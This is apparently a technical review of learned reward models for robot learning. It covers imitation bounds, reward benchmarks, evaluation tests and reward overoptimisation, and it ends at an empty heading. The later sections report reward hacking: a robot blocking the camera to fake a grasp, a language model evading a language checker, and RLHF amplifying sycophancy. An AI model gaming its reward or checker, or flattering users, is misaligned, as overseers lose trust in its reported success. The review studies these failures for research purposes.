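The second column qualifies the claim that one expert recording is enough. In four of the five settings, the imperfect data also contained 30 or 200 expert recordings, which included actions but were not labeled as expert. TGE's main achievement in those settings was finding these recordings. Without them, its best average was 79.7, well below the expert's but still above the other methods'.

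The algorithm mattered as much as the reward. With random data and 30 hidden expert recordings, the same reward led to a score of 98.9 with ReBRAC and 48.9 with IQL. Qu and colleagues adapted ReBRAC to copy actions more closely where the learned reward was high, so ReBRAC's advantage over DILO and PW-DICE does not come from the reward alone.

On the Adroit hand, TGE with ReBRAC beat DILO when the imperfect data came from people, scoring 101.4 on opening a door and 109.6 on hammering. But when the data came from a policy that had learned to copy people, TGE with ReBRAC scored 11.2 on the door, compared with DILO's 100.9. The imperfect data always showed the task being tested, so TGE reduces the need for expert recordings of a task but still requires other data on it.

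### How the number of recordings enters a guarantee

*Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) proves a bound on how many recordings an agent needs when it sees only the expert's observations. The paper's algorithm, FAIL, learns a separate policy for each step of the task. It starts with the first step, chooses a policy that leads to observations like the expert's at the second, then fixes that policy and moves on. At each step, a set of discriminators compares the learner's observations with the expert's.

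Suppose the task has *H* steps and *K* possible actions, and the algorithm chooses from |Π| policies and |F| discriminators at each step. Ignoring a constant factor, the number of expert recordings is

$$n = \frac{K\,\ln\left(|\Pi|\,|F|\,H/\delta\right)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The learner's expected cost then exceeds the expert's by at most about $H^2(\varepsilon + \varepsilon_F)$, with probability at least 1 − δ. Cost here measures failure and is at most 1. More recordings reduce ε, but they don't reduce $\varepsilon_F$, the error that arises when the discriminators are too simple to represent how present observations affect later cost.

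The number of possible observations does not appear in the formula, which matters for camera images because there are far too many possible images to record. The number of candidate policies appears only inside a logarithm, so choosing among many more policies takes only somewhat more data. But halving ε takes four times as many recordings.

The bound is not a practical estimate of how many recordings to collect. For a task with 50 steps and five actions, a million policies, a million discriminators and δ = 0.05, limiting the ε part of the extra cost to 0.1 would take about 100 billion recordings, again ignoring the constant. Sun and colleagues tested FAIL with 6, 12 and 25 recordings. It did better than a version of GAIL that doesn't use actions on tasks where an arm had to reach a target, but not consistently on a swimming task.

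They also prove that discriminators can be too powerful. Two camera images are almost never identical, so a discriminator that can memorise every image will separate the expert's recordings from the learner's even if the learner behaves exactly like the expert. A good policy and a bad one then look equally unlike the expert. Limiting the discriminators avoids this, but may increase $\varepsilon_F$.

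In theory, even a single recording can greatly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. In a maze that branches in two at each of 20 steps, with a reward at only one end point, trial and error may take on the order of a million attempts. An agent with one recording of the expert's route can test at each branch which action leads to the next recorded position, so the number of attempts grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Sun and colleagues designed this family of tasks to make the difference as large as possible.

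None of these guarantees covers a new task, because the proofs compare the learner with one expert in the same environment and under the same cost function. With enough recordings of an expert lifting a lid, the learner could match the expert at lifting that lid. But however many of those recordings it has, the theorem gives no bound for opening a drawer, because there are no expert observations of that task to match.

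### Learning from videos of other tasks

Chen and colleagues tested whether training on videos of more tasks helps a reward work on new ones. Their method, DVD, gives each pair of videos a score *R* between 0 and 1. Training raises ln *R* for pairs that show the same task and ln(1 − *R*) for pairs that do not. To specify a new task, a person supplies one video of someone doing it. The robot then uses a separate model to predict what different sequences of actions would look like, and chooses one of the five sequences whose predicted videos best match the supplied one.

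In the main test on new tasks, DVD was trained on robot videos of three tasks, plus videos of people doing 3, 6, 9 or 12 tasks, none of which was a test task. The table gives success rates for a simulated arm.

| Training videos | Close drawer | Turn faucet | Push cup | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 20.0% | 9.0% | 32.3% | 20.4% |
| Robot only | 67.3% | 1.0% | 29.7% | 32.7% |
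| Robot and 3 human tasks | 66.3% | 19.3% | 40.0% | 41.9% |
| Robot and 6 human tasks | 59.0% | 17.0% | 56.3% | 44.1% |
| Robot and 9 human tasks | 57.7% | 52.7% | 55.0% | 55.1% |
| Robot and 12 human tasks | 31.7% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 46.0% |

The average rises as human tasks are added, up to nine, and then falls, mostly because the arm gets worse at closing the drawer. With the robot-only reward, the arm did best on the drawer but almost never turned the faucet. Chen and colleagues suggest that this reward sent the arm to the same area whatever the task, so success with the drawer is not good evidence that the reward identified the task.

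A real robot arm in an unfamiliar scene completed an unseen task in 6 of 20 attempts with robot videos alone, 14 with six human tasks added, and 9 with twelve. With so few attempts, the drop from 14 to 9 could easily be chance. The simulated and real results both support adding some human tasks, but they do not show how many is best.

They also do not separate variety from quantity, because each additional task brought in all its videos, at least 853. The tasks were also not new to every part of the system, because DVD's video encoder had already trained on all 220,837 videos in the human dataset, which includes actions such as closing and pushing things.

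In unfamiliar scenes with known tasks, human videos raised success by about 20 percentage points on average, and the number of tasks those videos covered mattered less. Cutting the robot videos from 120 to 20 per task lowered success only slightly, though that test still used thousands of human videos.

### More variety for the same amount of data

Later experiments hold the amount of data fixed. The most relevant is in *RynnValue* (2026), which presents a model that predicts temporal distance, a measure closely related to progress. The paper reduces the training data either by keeping every task but fewer recordings of each, or by keeping all the recordings of fewer tasks. For example, 100 tasks with 50 recordings each and 50 tasks with 100 each both give 5,000 recordings. On unseen tasks, adding tasks kept reducing the error across the whole range, while the benefit of more recordings per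 task soon levelled off. The test measured errors in predicted time, so it does not show whether the model would recognise a failed attempt or train a good policy.

Most other controlled tests concern policies trained with actions, so they are indirect evidence about rewards. For *π0.7* (2026), a general-purpose robot policy, removing the most varied 20% of the training data hurt performance on unseen tasks significantly more than removing a random 20%. In *EgoVerse* (2026), spreading a fixed two hours of human video across more demonstrators helped the policy generalise to new people. Across its experiments, varying the scenes improved results most reliably. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) also found variety of scenes more useful than variety of skills.

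The best kind of variety in training depends on what will be new in later situations. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compares training on eight scenes with one object to training on eight objects with one scene each. Varied scenes gave a 6.6-point advantage in unseen scenes, and varied objects gave a 9.4-point advantage on unseen objects.

Each setting still needs several recordings. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that adding environments and objects helped more than adding demonstrations of each. According to *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which reviews these results, the benefit of adding demonstrations levelled off at about 50 per combination of environment and object. With 32 such combinations, a policy succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new environments.

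If a builder can make 50 recordings of the saucepan task and the robot will work in unfamiliar kitchens, five recordings in each of ten kitchens are probably better than 50 in one. If the pans will be unfamiliar too, the pans in the recordings should also vary. Using lids of different weights also helps to determine the reward itself, because it shows how the expert behaves under different dynamics.

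Failed attempts need variety too. *RoboReward* (2026) found that real failures from a single robot platform were not enough to train a reward model that worked across many scenes and robots. The model also needed artificial failures, made by pairing a successful video with the wrong instruction or cutting it off before the task was done. Hundreds of recordings of the lid being dropped in one kitchen could have the same weakness.

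## Testing a learned reward on unfamiliar tasks before using it

Before a robot trains on a learned reward in a new kitchen, the builder can test the reward on recorded attempts of known quality. For the saucepan lid, the builder would film successes, failures and attempts in between, then compare the reward's scores with what happened. This test doesn't require training a policy. Successful attempts are the least informative, though they are the easiest to collect.

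### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

The weakest test uses expert recordings that the builder left out of training. The reward should score them about as highly as the training recordings, and a progress reward should rise during each one. This test would catch a fault like VIPER's lower scores on unfamiliar expert videos. It can't catch a reward that scores videos too highly, because a function that gives every video the maximum score would pass. A function that only tracks elapsed time would also pass, with a perfect value-order correlation (VOC).

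Comparing expert behaviour with random movement exposes both the generous function and the clock. But this is an easy test, as it was for VIPER, and a reward for smooth motion near an object would pass it whatever the task. *Robometer* describes a harder test that keeps the skilled behaviour and changes the instruction. The researchers paired each successful video with every instruction and scored all the pairs, of which only the matching ones should score highly. This test catches a reward for skilled movement in general but may miss a reward for touching the right object.

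Near-misses are harder again. The builder might film the fingers closing beside the knob, the lid rising and then slipping, and a clean lift, and check whether the scores put the three in order. Kendall's τ measures the agreement:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If the reward swaps the two failures, two pairs are right and one is wrong, so τ = 0.33. Random scores give an average τ of 0. A high τ supports using the reward to choose among finished attempts, but it doesn't measure how accurate the scores are during an attempt, which matters if a policy trains on them.

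Testing those scores requires attempts in which the robot loses progress. If the lid falls back onto the pan, for example, the score should fall too. The attempts should include more than one kind of setback, because the score may fall when the lid visibly drops but not when the robot places it on the wrong pan.

In the hardest test, the camera that provides the learned reward's input can't see the outcome, perhaps because the robot's arm is in the way, but a second camera records it. The learned reward should report that the evidence is insufficient. A low score may punish a success, and a high score would let a robot earn reward by blocking the camera. Most learned rewards can't pass this test because they output only a number.

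The number of attempts tested also matters. If none of 20 failed attempts gets a passing score, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. That figure assumes that later failures resemble the 20 tested, which may not hold once training pushes a policy toward high scores.

### How three large reward models are trained

Three projects from 2026 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL, an openly available model that takes images and text. They differ mainly in how far they go beyond expert recordings.

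Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) stay closest to expert data in *Large Reward Models*. They sampled demonstrations from 24 sources, including 20 collections of real robot data, took 11 evenly spaced frames from each recording, and labelled each frame with its position in time, from 0 to 1. They then trained three separate models on these frames, one to estimate progress, one to decide whether the task is complete, and one to pick which of two frames is nearer the goal. They added no failed attempts, so a later frame always counts as better.

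*RoboReward* presents models that take a video of a whole attempt and grade the final state from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Most of the training videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of about a million robot demonstrations, nearly all successful. The artificial failures mentioned earlier are shortened or relabelled versions of these videos. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success when relabelled "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure when relabelled "clean the pot". The training data also includes real successes and failures from RoboArena, a project in which people run robot policies at several sites and score each attempt.

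Robometer goes furthest in learning from failed attempts. About 140,000 of its roughly one million training recordings come from collections that mix good and bad attempts, and most of those 140,000 are simulated. A failed attempt is hard to label with a progress value at every frame, so Robometer also learns from comparisons. Given two videos and an instruction, it predicts which video carries out the instruction better. The worse video may be a failed attempt, a success at another task, or an expert video with part of it reversed. Both videos have eight frames, so Robometer can't use length to predict which is better.

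| | Large Reward Models | RoboReward | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main output | Progress, completion or the better of two frames | Grade from 1 to 5 for the final state | Progress and success at each frame, and the better of two videos |
| Altered instructions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Altered videos | No | Cut short | Partly reversed |
| Real failed attempts | No | Yes, with human scores | Yes, many without scores |

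### Results on held-out recordings

Wu and colleagues compared their models with the original Qwen3-VL on held-out data. The average error in progress fell from 0.378 to 0.302, and the share of estimates within 0.2 of the label rose from 42.0% to 50.6%. These results are modest, since always answering 0.5 would give an average error of 0.27 if the test frames were spread evenly over the 11 labels, as in training. Accuracy at judging completion barely changed, from 69.2% to 69.4%.

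Wu and colleagues ran a harder test on 80 attempts at unfamiliar simulated tasks, some by a policy trained only on demonstrations and some by the same policy after reinforcement learning. On the first policy's attempts, the progress model ordered 80.1% of pairs the same way as the simulator's own signals. The completion model did so for 45.4%, perhaps because its yes-or-no answers produce many ties. Both models did better on the attempts made after reinforcement learning, at 93.4% and 63.9%. A test on a well-trained policy can therefore make a reward look more reliable than it will be at the start of training, when the policy makes the most mistakes.

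RoboReward introduces RoboRewardBench, a test set of 2,831 videos of 14 kinds of robot. No task description appears in both the training and test sets, and a person checked every grade. The larger RoboReward model had an average error of 0.665 on the five-point scale, the lowest of 22 models, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 0.691. On a two-armed xArm robot, however, its error was 1.394, which is worse than the 1.2 that always answering 3 would give if all five grades were equally common. On another robot's videos, its error was 0.890, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.495. A low average error across robots is therefore weak evidence that a model will grade any one robot accurately.

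The test is also limited because, apart from 1,000 RoboArena videos, its failures come from the same altered instructions and shortened videos that RoboReward trained on. When the researchers left these artificial failures out of the smaller model's training, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena barely changed, from 0.806 to 0.797. They concluded from this that failures from one platform are not enough, but another explanation is possible. Without the artificial failures, every training video from outside RoboArena had the top grade, so the model could have learned that robots elsewhere always succeed. Real failures from those other robots would test which explanation is right.

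The Robometer researchers recorded new attempts at three institutions, in scenes and from camera angles absent from the training data. The paper's text gives 976 recordings, but a table in it gives 571. The attempts include failures, poor executions and successes. The table shows how three versions of Robometer did. The last column is the average difference in final score between successful and failed attempts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

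| Training | VOC | Kendall's τ | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The three versions have similar VOC scores, but the last ranks attempts far better than the first. Without ties, a τ of 0.31 means 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47 on the same attempts. When the researchers trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, it scored 0.55, so most of its advantage over them came from the additional data rather than the method.

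### RRM-Bench-1K: setbacks, wrong placements and hidden outcomes

The survey by Liang and colleagues also introduces a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, designed for the two hardest tests. Its 1,117 videos show robots controlled by learned policies attempting 52 tasks, so the failures arose naturally. Annotators marked when each condition of a task became true and when it stopped being true. This gives a reference curve that falls when the robot undoes its work. The videos fall into four suites, plus ordinary successes and failures for comparison:

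1. *Motion without effect.* The robot wipes a table with an empty gripper, or presses a switch that doesn't flip.
2. *Wrong object or destination.* The grasp and release both work, but the item lands in the wrong basket.
3. *Achievement later lost.* The robot puts books on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over.
4. *Hidden outcome.* The robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer while its wrist camera shows only the drawer's front.

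Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators. Most were specialised reward models, and seven were general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Many videos show the same attempt from different cameras, and the published figures imply fewer than 220 separate attempts, so some results below are based on small samples.

Final scores were good enough for choosing among finished attempts. In 28 tasks with attempts of varying quality, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, and Flora-Rewarder, a specialised model, did so 75% of the time, compared with 44% for random choice. When Liang and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring tenth of attempts, every attempt selected using Robometer was a full success, compared with 93% for RoboReward and 47% for random selection.

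Wu and colleagues had already used their progress model this way. They collected 60 attempts at each of four real tasks, discarded those with low scores, and trained the robots to imitate the rest, with extra copies of the best attempts in the training data. Success rose on all four tasks, for example from 46.7% to 61.7% on opening a drawer. With scores from the original Qwen3-VL instead, success on the drawer fell to 18.3%, but success on pulling a tissue from a box was higher than with the progress model's scores.

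Some evaluators are unsafe even as filters. Liang and colleagues counted how many of 34 failed attempts from the first two suites each evaluator scored at least as high as a typical success at the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 56% for Wu and colleagues' progress model and 72% for VLAC-8B, another specialised model.

Scores during an attempt were much less reliable. The benchmark compares moments one second apart and checks whether the score moved in the same direction as the reference curve. The curve falls in 1,702 of the 17,381 comparisons where it changes. The table includes an F1 score for these falls, which combines the share of real falls detected with the share of reported falls that were real, and is 1 for a perfect evaluator. The clock is a control that ignores the video.

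| Evaluator | VOC | Kendall's τ | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Large Reward Models, progress | 0.198 | 0.157 | 0.136 |
| RoboReward, smaller model | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

No evaluator reliably detected lost progress. GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video, detected about a quarter of the drops in progress, and 74% of the drops it reported were real. Robometer detected slightly more, 26%, but only 18% of its reported drops were real. RoboReward detected 4%. It is designed to grade finished attempts, and its five grades are too coarse to register most changes, so a builder could reasonably use it as a filter but not as a reward at every step.

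How well models detected a fall in progress depended heavily on its cause. General-purpose models noticed dropped objects and failed releases at well above the rate at which they reported falls in general, but they barely exceeded that rate for placements at a wrong destination. A wrong placement looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the destination against the instruction. In one video, the robot released an item into the wrong basket and Claude Opus 5.5 raised its score to full progress. Specialised models did somewhat better, but none detected more than half of the wrong placements.

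Results on lost achievements were more encouraging, though they come from only 66 falls in seven attempts. Robometer detected 55% of these falls, and RoboReward detected none. VLAC-Cut had the best overall F1 for falls among specialised models using one camera, but it detected only 15% of the lost achievements, so a good overall score did not predict success on this suite.

When the camera hid the outcome, no evaluator could signal that evidence was missing. Liang and colleagues also tested videos that did not show the task at all. Six of the seven general-purpose models labeled 55% to 99% of cases as progress when comparing two frames at a time, partly because the prompt required them to choose between progress and regress. When the models scored the whole video, their scores stayed nearly constant. That is more sensible, but the score alone doesn't show whether the robot has stalled or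 is hidden from the camera.

With extra cameras providing three synchronised views, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for falls rose from 0.348 to 0.514 when it compared pairs of frames. For the lid, a second camera with a view under the gripper may therefore improve the reward more than a different model would.

### Do rewards need recordings of bad behaviour?

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that good reward models need many more recordings of failed, clumsy and dangerous behaviour, because a model learns to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable behaviour by seeing examples of both. Robot datasets mostly contain acceptable behaviour, because people who train policies by imitation filter out failures.

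Researchers tested three reward models against human judgements of RoboArena attempts: ReWiND, GVL and Robo-Dopamine, which estimates progress by comparing frames. On picking up and placing objects, the models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs of attempts. On tool use, agreement was only 52% to 62%, where chance is 50%. In a separate recording, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on a table without hitting a bowl. All three models kept giving high rewards even though the lid hit the bowl.

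Tian and colleagues' ranking method may make the models look worse than they are. They added up each model's scores over all frames, which favours attempts that reach a high score early and stay there. An attempt that stays at 0.8 for 100 frames gets 80, while one that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 100 frames and succeeds gets about 50. Comparing final scores would avoid this.

They then gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures raised agreement by about 8% on simple tasks. On the hardest tasks, agreement rose by about 10% only when the prompt also showed how the reward should change during a failed attempt. The examples came from the same tasks that GVL was judging, so the result supports collecting failures of each task to be judged, but it is weaker evidence that failures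 at some tasks help with others. Extra videos of successes would have been a useful control, because any added example of the task might help, whether or not it shows a failure.

The main argument for using only expert data is that it is easier to obtain. Many demonstrations already exist, and their timing provides labels without manual work. Recording failures takes robot time, can damage equipment and requires someone to judge what went wrong. Software can also create artificial failures from expert recordings. In the Robometer tests, more than two-thirds of the improvement in τ came from comparisons that used no recordings of failure.

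Tian and colleagues reply that shuffled or altered successes do not reproduce the mistakes a policy makes when it reacts to its own errors. They also propose that laboratories stop discarding failures from routine testing, which would remove much of the cost of producing them. RoboChallenge, the platform behind RRM-Bench-1K, had logged 44,461 finished attempts. Labelling is still expensive, although Robometer's comparisons reduce that cost because labellers only have to judge which attempt was better.

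Another objection is that large models have already been trained on plenty of accidents and mistakes from the internet. GPT-6.1 Sol's results on RRM-Bench-1K give this some support, since it beat every specialised model with one camera at detecting falls. But it missed most of them, and its training data is not public. The models may also lack information such as contact forces, which no amount of video would supply. Tian and colleagues point out, though, that people can judge these attempts from the same videos, so missing sensor data can't be the whole explanation.

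Training on failures does not guarantee a good reward either. VLAC-Cut trained on recordings with failures, setbacks and recoveries, yet it scored half of the 34 failed attempts in RRM-Bench-1K's first two suites as highly as typical successes. In the Robometer paper, the original Qwen3-VL reached a τ of at most 0.10 after fine-tuning on 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections, compared with 0.80 for Robometer after the same fine-tuning. Failures may be useful only when the model has also learned from comparisons across many tasks.

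A fair experiment would train the same model on three datasets that cost the same to produce. One would contain only expert recordings, the second would add artificial failures made from those recordings, and the third would replace some of the expert recordings with real failures. All three models would score natural robot failures on tasks absent from every dataset. Each model's success threshold should accept the same share of real successes, say 90%, so that their false positive rates can be compared. The results should be reported separately for drops, wrong destinations and lost achievements, because an average could hide the fact that a reward ignores the destination. If training on artificial failures gave as few false positives as training on real ones in every category, expert-only data would be enough for filtering. A reward for training policies would also need testing on the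 behaviour those policies produce while they optimise it.

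## What happens when a policy is trained against the learned reward

Testing a learned reward on recorded attempts can miss a rare error that training then reinforces, because training makes the policy's own high-scoring attempts more common. If a robot hides the saucepan lid behind its gripper in one of every 1,000 early attempts, and the reward still scores those attempts as successes, a test on 200 recorded attempts has an 82% chance of including none of them. A training run of 5,000 attempts will include about five, and each one makes the policy a little more likely to hide the lid again.

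*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a real case in which people watched a robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. Because they saw it from only one angle, the robot learned to put its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The fault did not come from a badly trained network, since people made the judgments.

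Much of the early measurement of this effect used language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then trained language models against the smaller reward models. The language models' scores from the small reward model kept rising, while their scores from the large one rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy, the large model's score roughly followed *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*), where *a* and *b* are fitted constants. For example, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the score peaks at *d* ≈ 2.7 and returns to its starting level at *d* ≈ 7.4. More training data for the small reward model made the problem less severe.

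### Rising reward without a single success

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case in robotics. A simulated arm had to assemble a nut, and its only reward was Qwen3-VL's yes-or-no answer to whether the attempt had succeeded. The predicted reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. Qwen3-VL often answered yes too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the object.

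Their repair, Demo2Reward, leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its instruction before training begins. It uses three to ten demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete. The method cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at successive frames, so many of the clips show an unfinished task. A second model receives the current instruction, along with examples of clips that were misjudged under it, and proposes a new instruction. The method keeps the new instruction if it increases

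$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips accepted}$$

Because the weight is small, a false positive lowers the score far more than a missed success does. An instruction that always leads to "no" also scores 1.00, close to the maximum of 1.01, so a search can get stuck on one. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run ten separate searches of 100 steps and keep the best instruction.

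On a task where an arm moves a can, the search reduced false positives from 26.1% to 0%, but the share of successes recognised fell from 100% to 68.8%. These figures come from the same clips used in the search. The clips show only good demonstrations, cut off at various points, so a clumsy attempt could still count as a success.

On four Meta-World tasks, the new instructions raised success rates by up to 40% over the original ones. With them, a real robot arm learned to put a lid on a pot about as reliably as with a hand-made success check, and after about 100 attempts its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction. The agents received no true rewards while practising, but they did learn from the actions in the demonstrations, and they practised in the setting where the demonstrations had been recorded.

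Gumbsch and colleagues warn that an instruction could overfit to the demonstrations and fail if the scene later looks different. One instruction used the word "red" for a blue stick, which apparently matched how the model perceived it, but that description might stop working under different lighting.

### Why false positives do more damage

*RoboReward* gives examples of both types of error from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel, and 2 out of 5 to one that had successfully opened a drawer. The first error teaches the robot to stop early, while the second only reduces the reward for success.

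*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that false positives lowered the final score more than false negatives did in games where agents received a sparse task reward as well as a learned one. Agents with rewards from vision-language models often did worse than agents with only an exploration bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult adventure game, the agents with learned rewards repeated easy actions that earned those rewards, such as moving in a particular direction, even though they also received the correct task reward.

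A language-model experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) suggests how many missed successes training can tolerate. A checker rejected every answer written in English, even correct ones. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task. Another inserted repetitive English words that confused the checker's language detector. But when a checker rejects every answer in a subject area, the model can't learn from that area.

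If Demo2Reward misses 31% of successes roughly at random, the main effect will be slower training. If it misses every success in which the can starts on the left, the robot may never learn to handle those cases. A builder should check which successes the reward misses, as well as how many.

A simpler way to reduce false positives is to require more confidence. *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as successful only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 attempts labelled by people, this threshold produced far fewer false positives than asking the model for a yes-or-no answer.

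### Opening the wrong drawer

Training against a learned reward can also work well. In *Robometer*, a real robot practised using only Robometer's rewards and success judgements, and people stepped in only to reset the scene. Success on a one-stage task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. It reached only 55% with RoboReward's scores, because RoboReward often gave the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%.

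Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *CRITICHACK* that Robometer can reinforce the same mistake. They told a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open, and as a wrong-drawer failure if it did not and the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. The simulator, not a reward model, measured both outcomes.

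The starting policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues trained copies of it on different rewards, with 5,040 attempts per run, and tested each policy on the same 512 set-ups. The true completion reward measured how far the middle drawer had opened. The table shows the average changes in percentage points across five runs each for Robometer and the true reward, and three runs for each of the other rewards.

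| Training reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success score | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, larger model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion reward | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point increase under the true reward is small enough that it could be due to chance. Someone tracking only the success rate under Robometer would have seen it rise from 17% to 27% and concluded that training was working.

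The published recipe rewards progress and ends an attempt once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, this threshold stopped 89% of the attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer, but only 73% of the successful ones. A robot practising without supervision would therefore often stop and receive a reward after opening the wrong drawer.

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical robot, without further training. Each row below covers 120 attempts.

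| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true completion reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained policies differ by 14.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. The rise in success under Robometer is small enough to be due to chance, so the physical-robot results are stronger evidence of harm than of benefit.

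### How high accuracy hid the fault

A common measure of a reward's accuracy is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. A perfect reward has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good.

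But 352 of the 424 failures were attempts in which the robot opened neither drawer far enough to count, and these are easy to recognise. Against them, the AUROC was .914. Against the 72 wrong-drawer failures it was .539, little better than a coin toss. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each type:

$$\frac{72}{424}\times .539 + \frac{352}{424}\times .914 \approx .850$$

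If Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about .76.

Luo and colleagues also scored the same kinds of video with different instructions. With the instruction "pick up the cup", all scores fell to about .01, so Robometer detected that the videos showed a different task. It also detected that a drawer had been opened, but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still averaged .75, while those that had opened the top drawer averaged .60.

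### Which outcomes become more common

The training result follows from a short calculation. Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where π₀ is the starting policy and β is the weight of the penalty. Let π(τ) be the probability of an attempt τ. Increasing π(τ) slightly changes the objective at a rate of

$$r(\tau) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} - \beta$$

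At the best policy, this rate must be the same for every attempt. Otherwise, shifting probability from an attempt with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the objective. Solving for π gives

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(\tau)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy therefore gives each attempt its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies this to the drawer task with β = 0.5, using each outcome's starting share and average Robometer score.

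| Outcome | Starting share | Score | exp(score/0.5) | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | .64 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | .61 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | .18 | 1.43 | 0.98 | 47% |

Wrong-drawer failures become more common although they score slightly lower than successes, because both replace the low-scoring failures. The shares measured after training on Robometer were similar, at 27%, 25% and 48%. The value of β is illustrative, and the calculation gives each class a single score. Actual scores vary within a class, and the exponential gives extra weight to the highest.

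When β is large, so that optimisation is weak, exp(*r*/β) is close to 1 + *r*/β. The new share of an outcome *c* is then approximately

$$p_c\left(1 + \frac{r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right)$$

where $p_c$ is its starting share, $r_c$ its mean score and $\bar r$ the mean score of all attempts. An outcome therefore grows if its mean reward is above the average, which is .32 here. Wrong-drawer failures, at .61, are well above it. Even with β = 5, their share would rise from 14.1% to 14.9%.

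*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs. It also gives an exact formula for any strength of optimisation, in which a behaviour becomes more common if it is positively correlated with exp(reward/β) under the starting policy. The change is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the behaviour's starting share, so a behaviour that the policy almost never shows grows slowly at first, however well it scores.

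Luo and colleagues tested the formula using the individual scores of all 512 starting attempts, choosing β to match the increase in reward that training had achieved. The formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. Across eight Robometer runs, both rose by about 10 points. The formula can only reweight what the starting policy already does, while training can also produce new behaviour.

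### When success starts to fall

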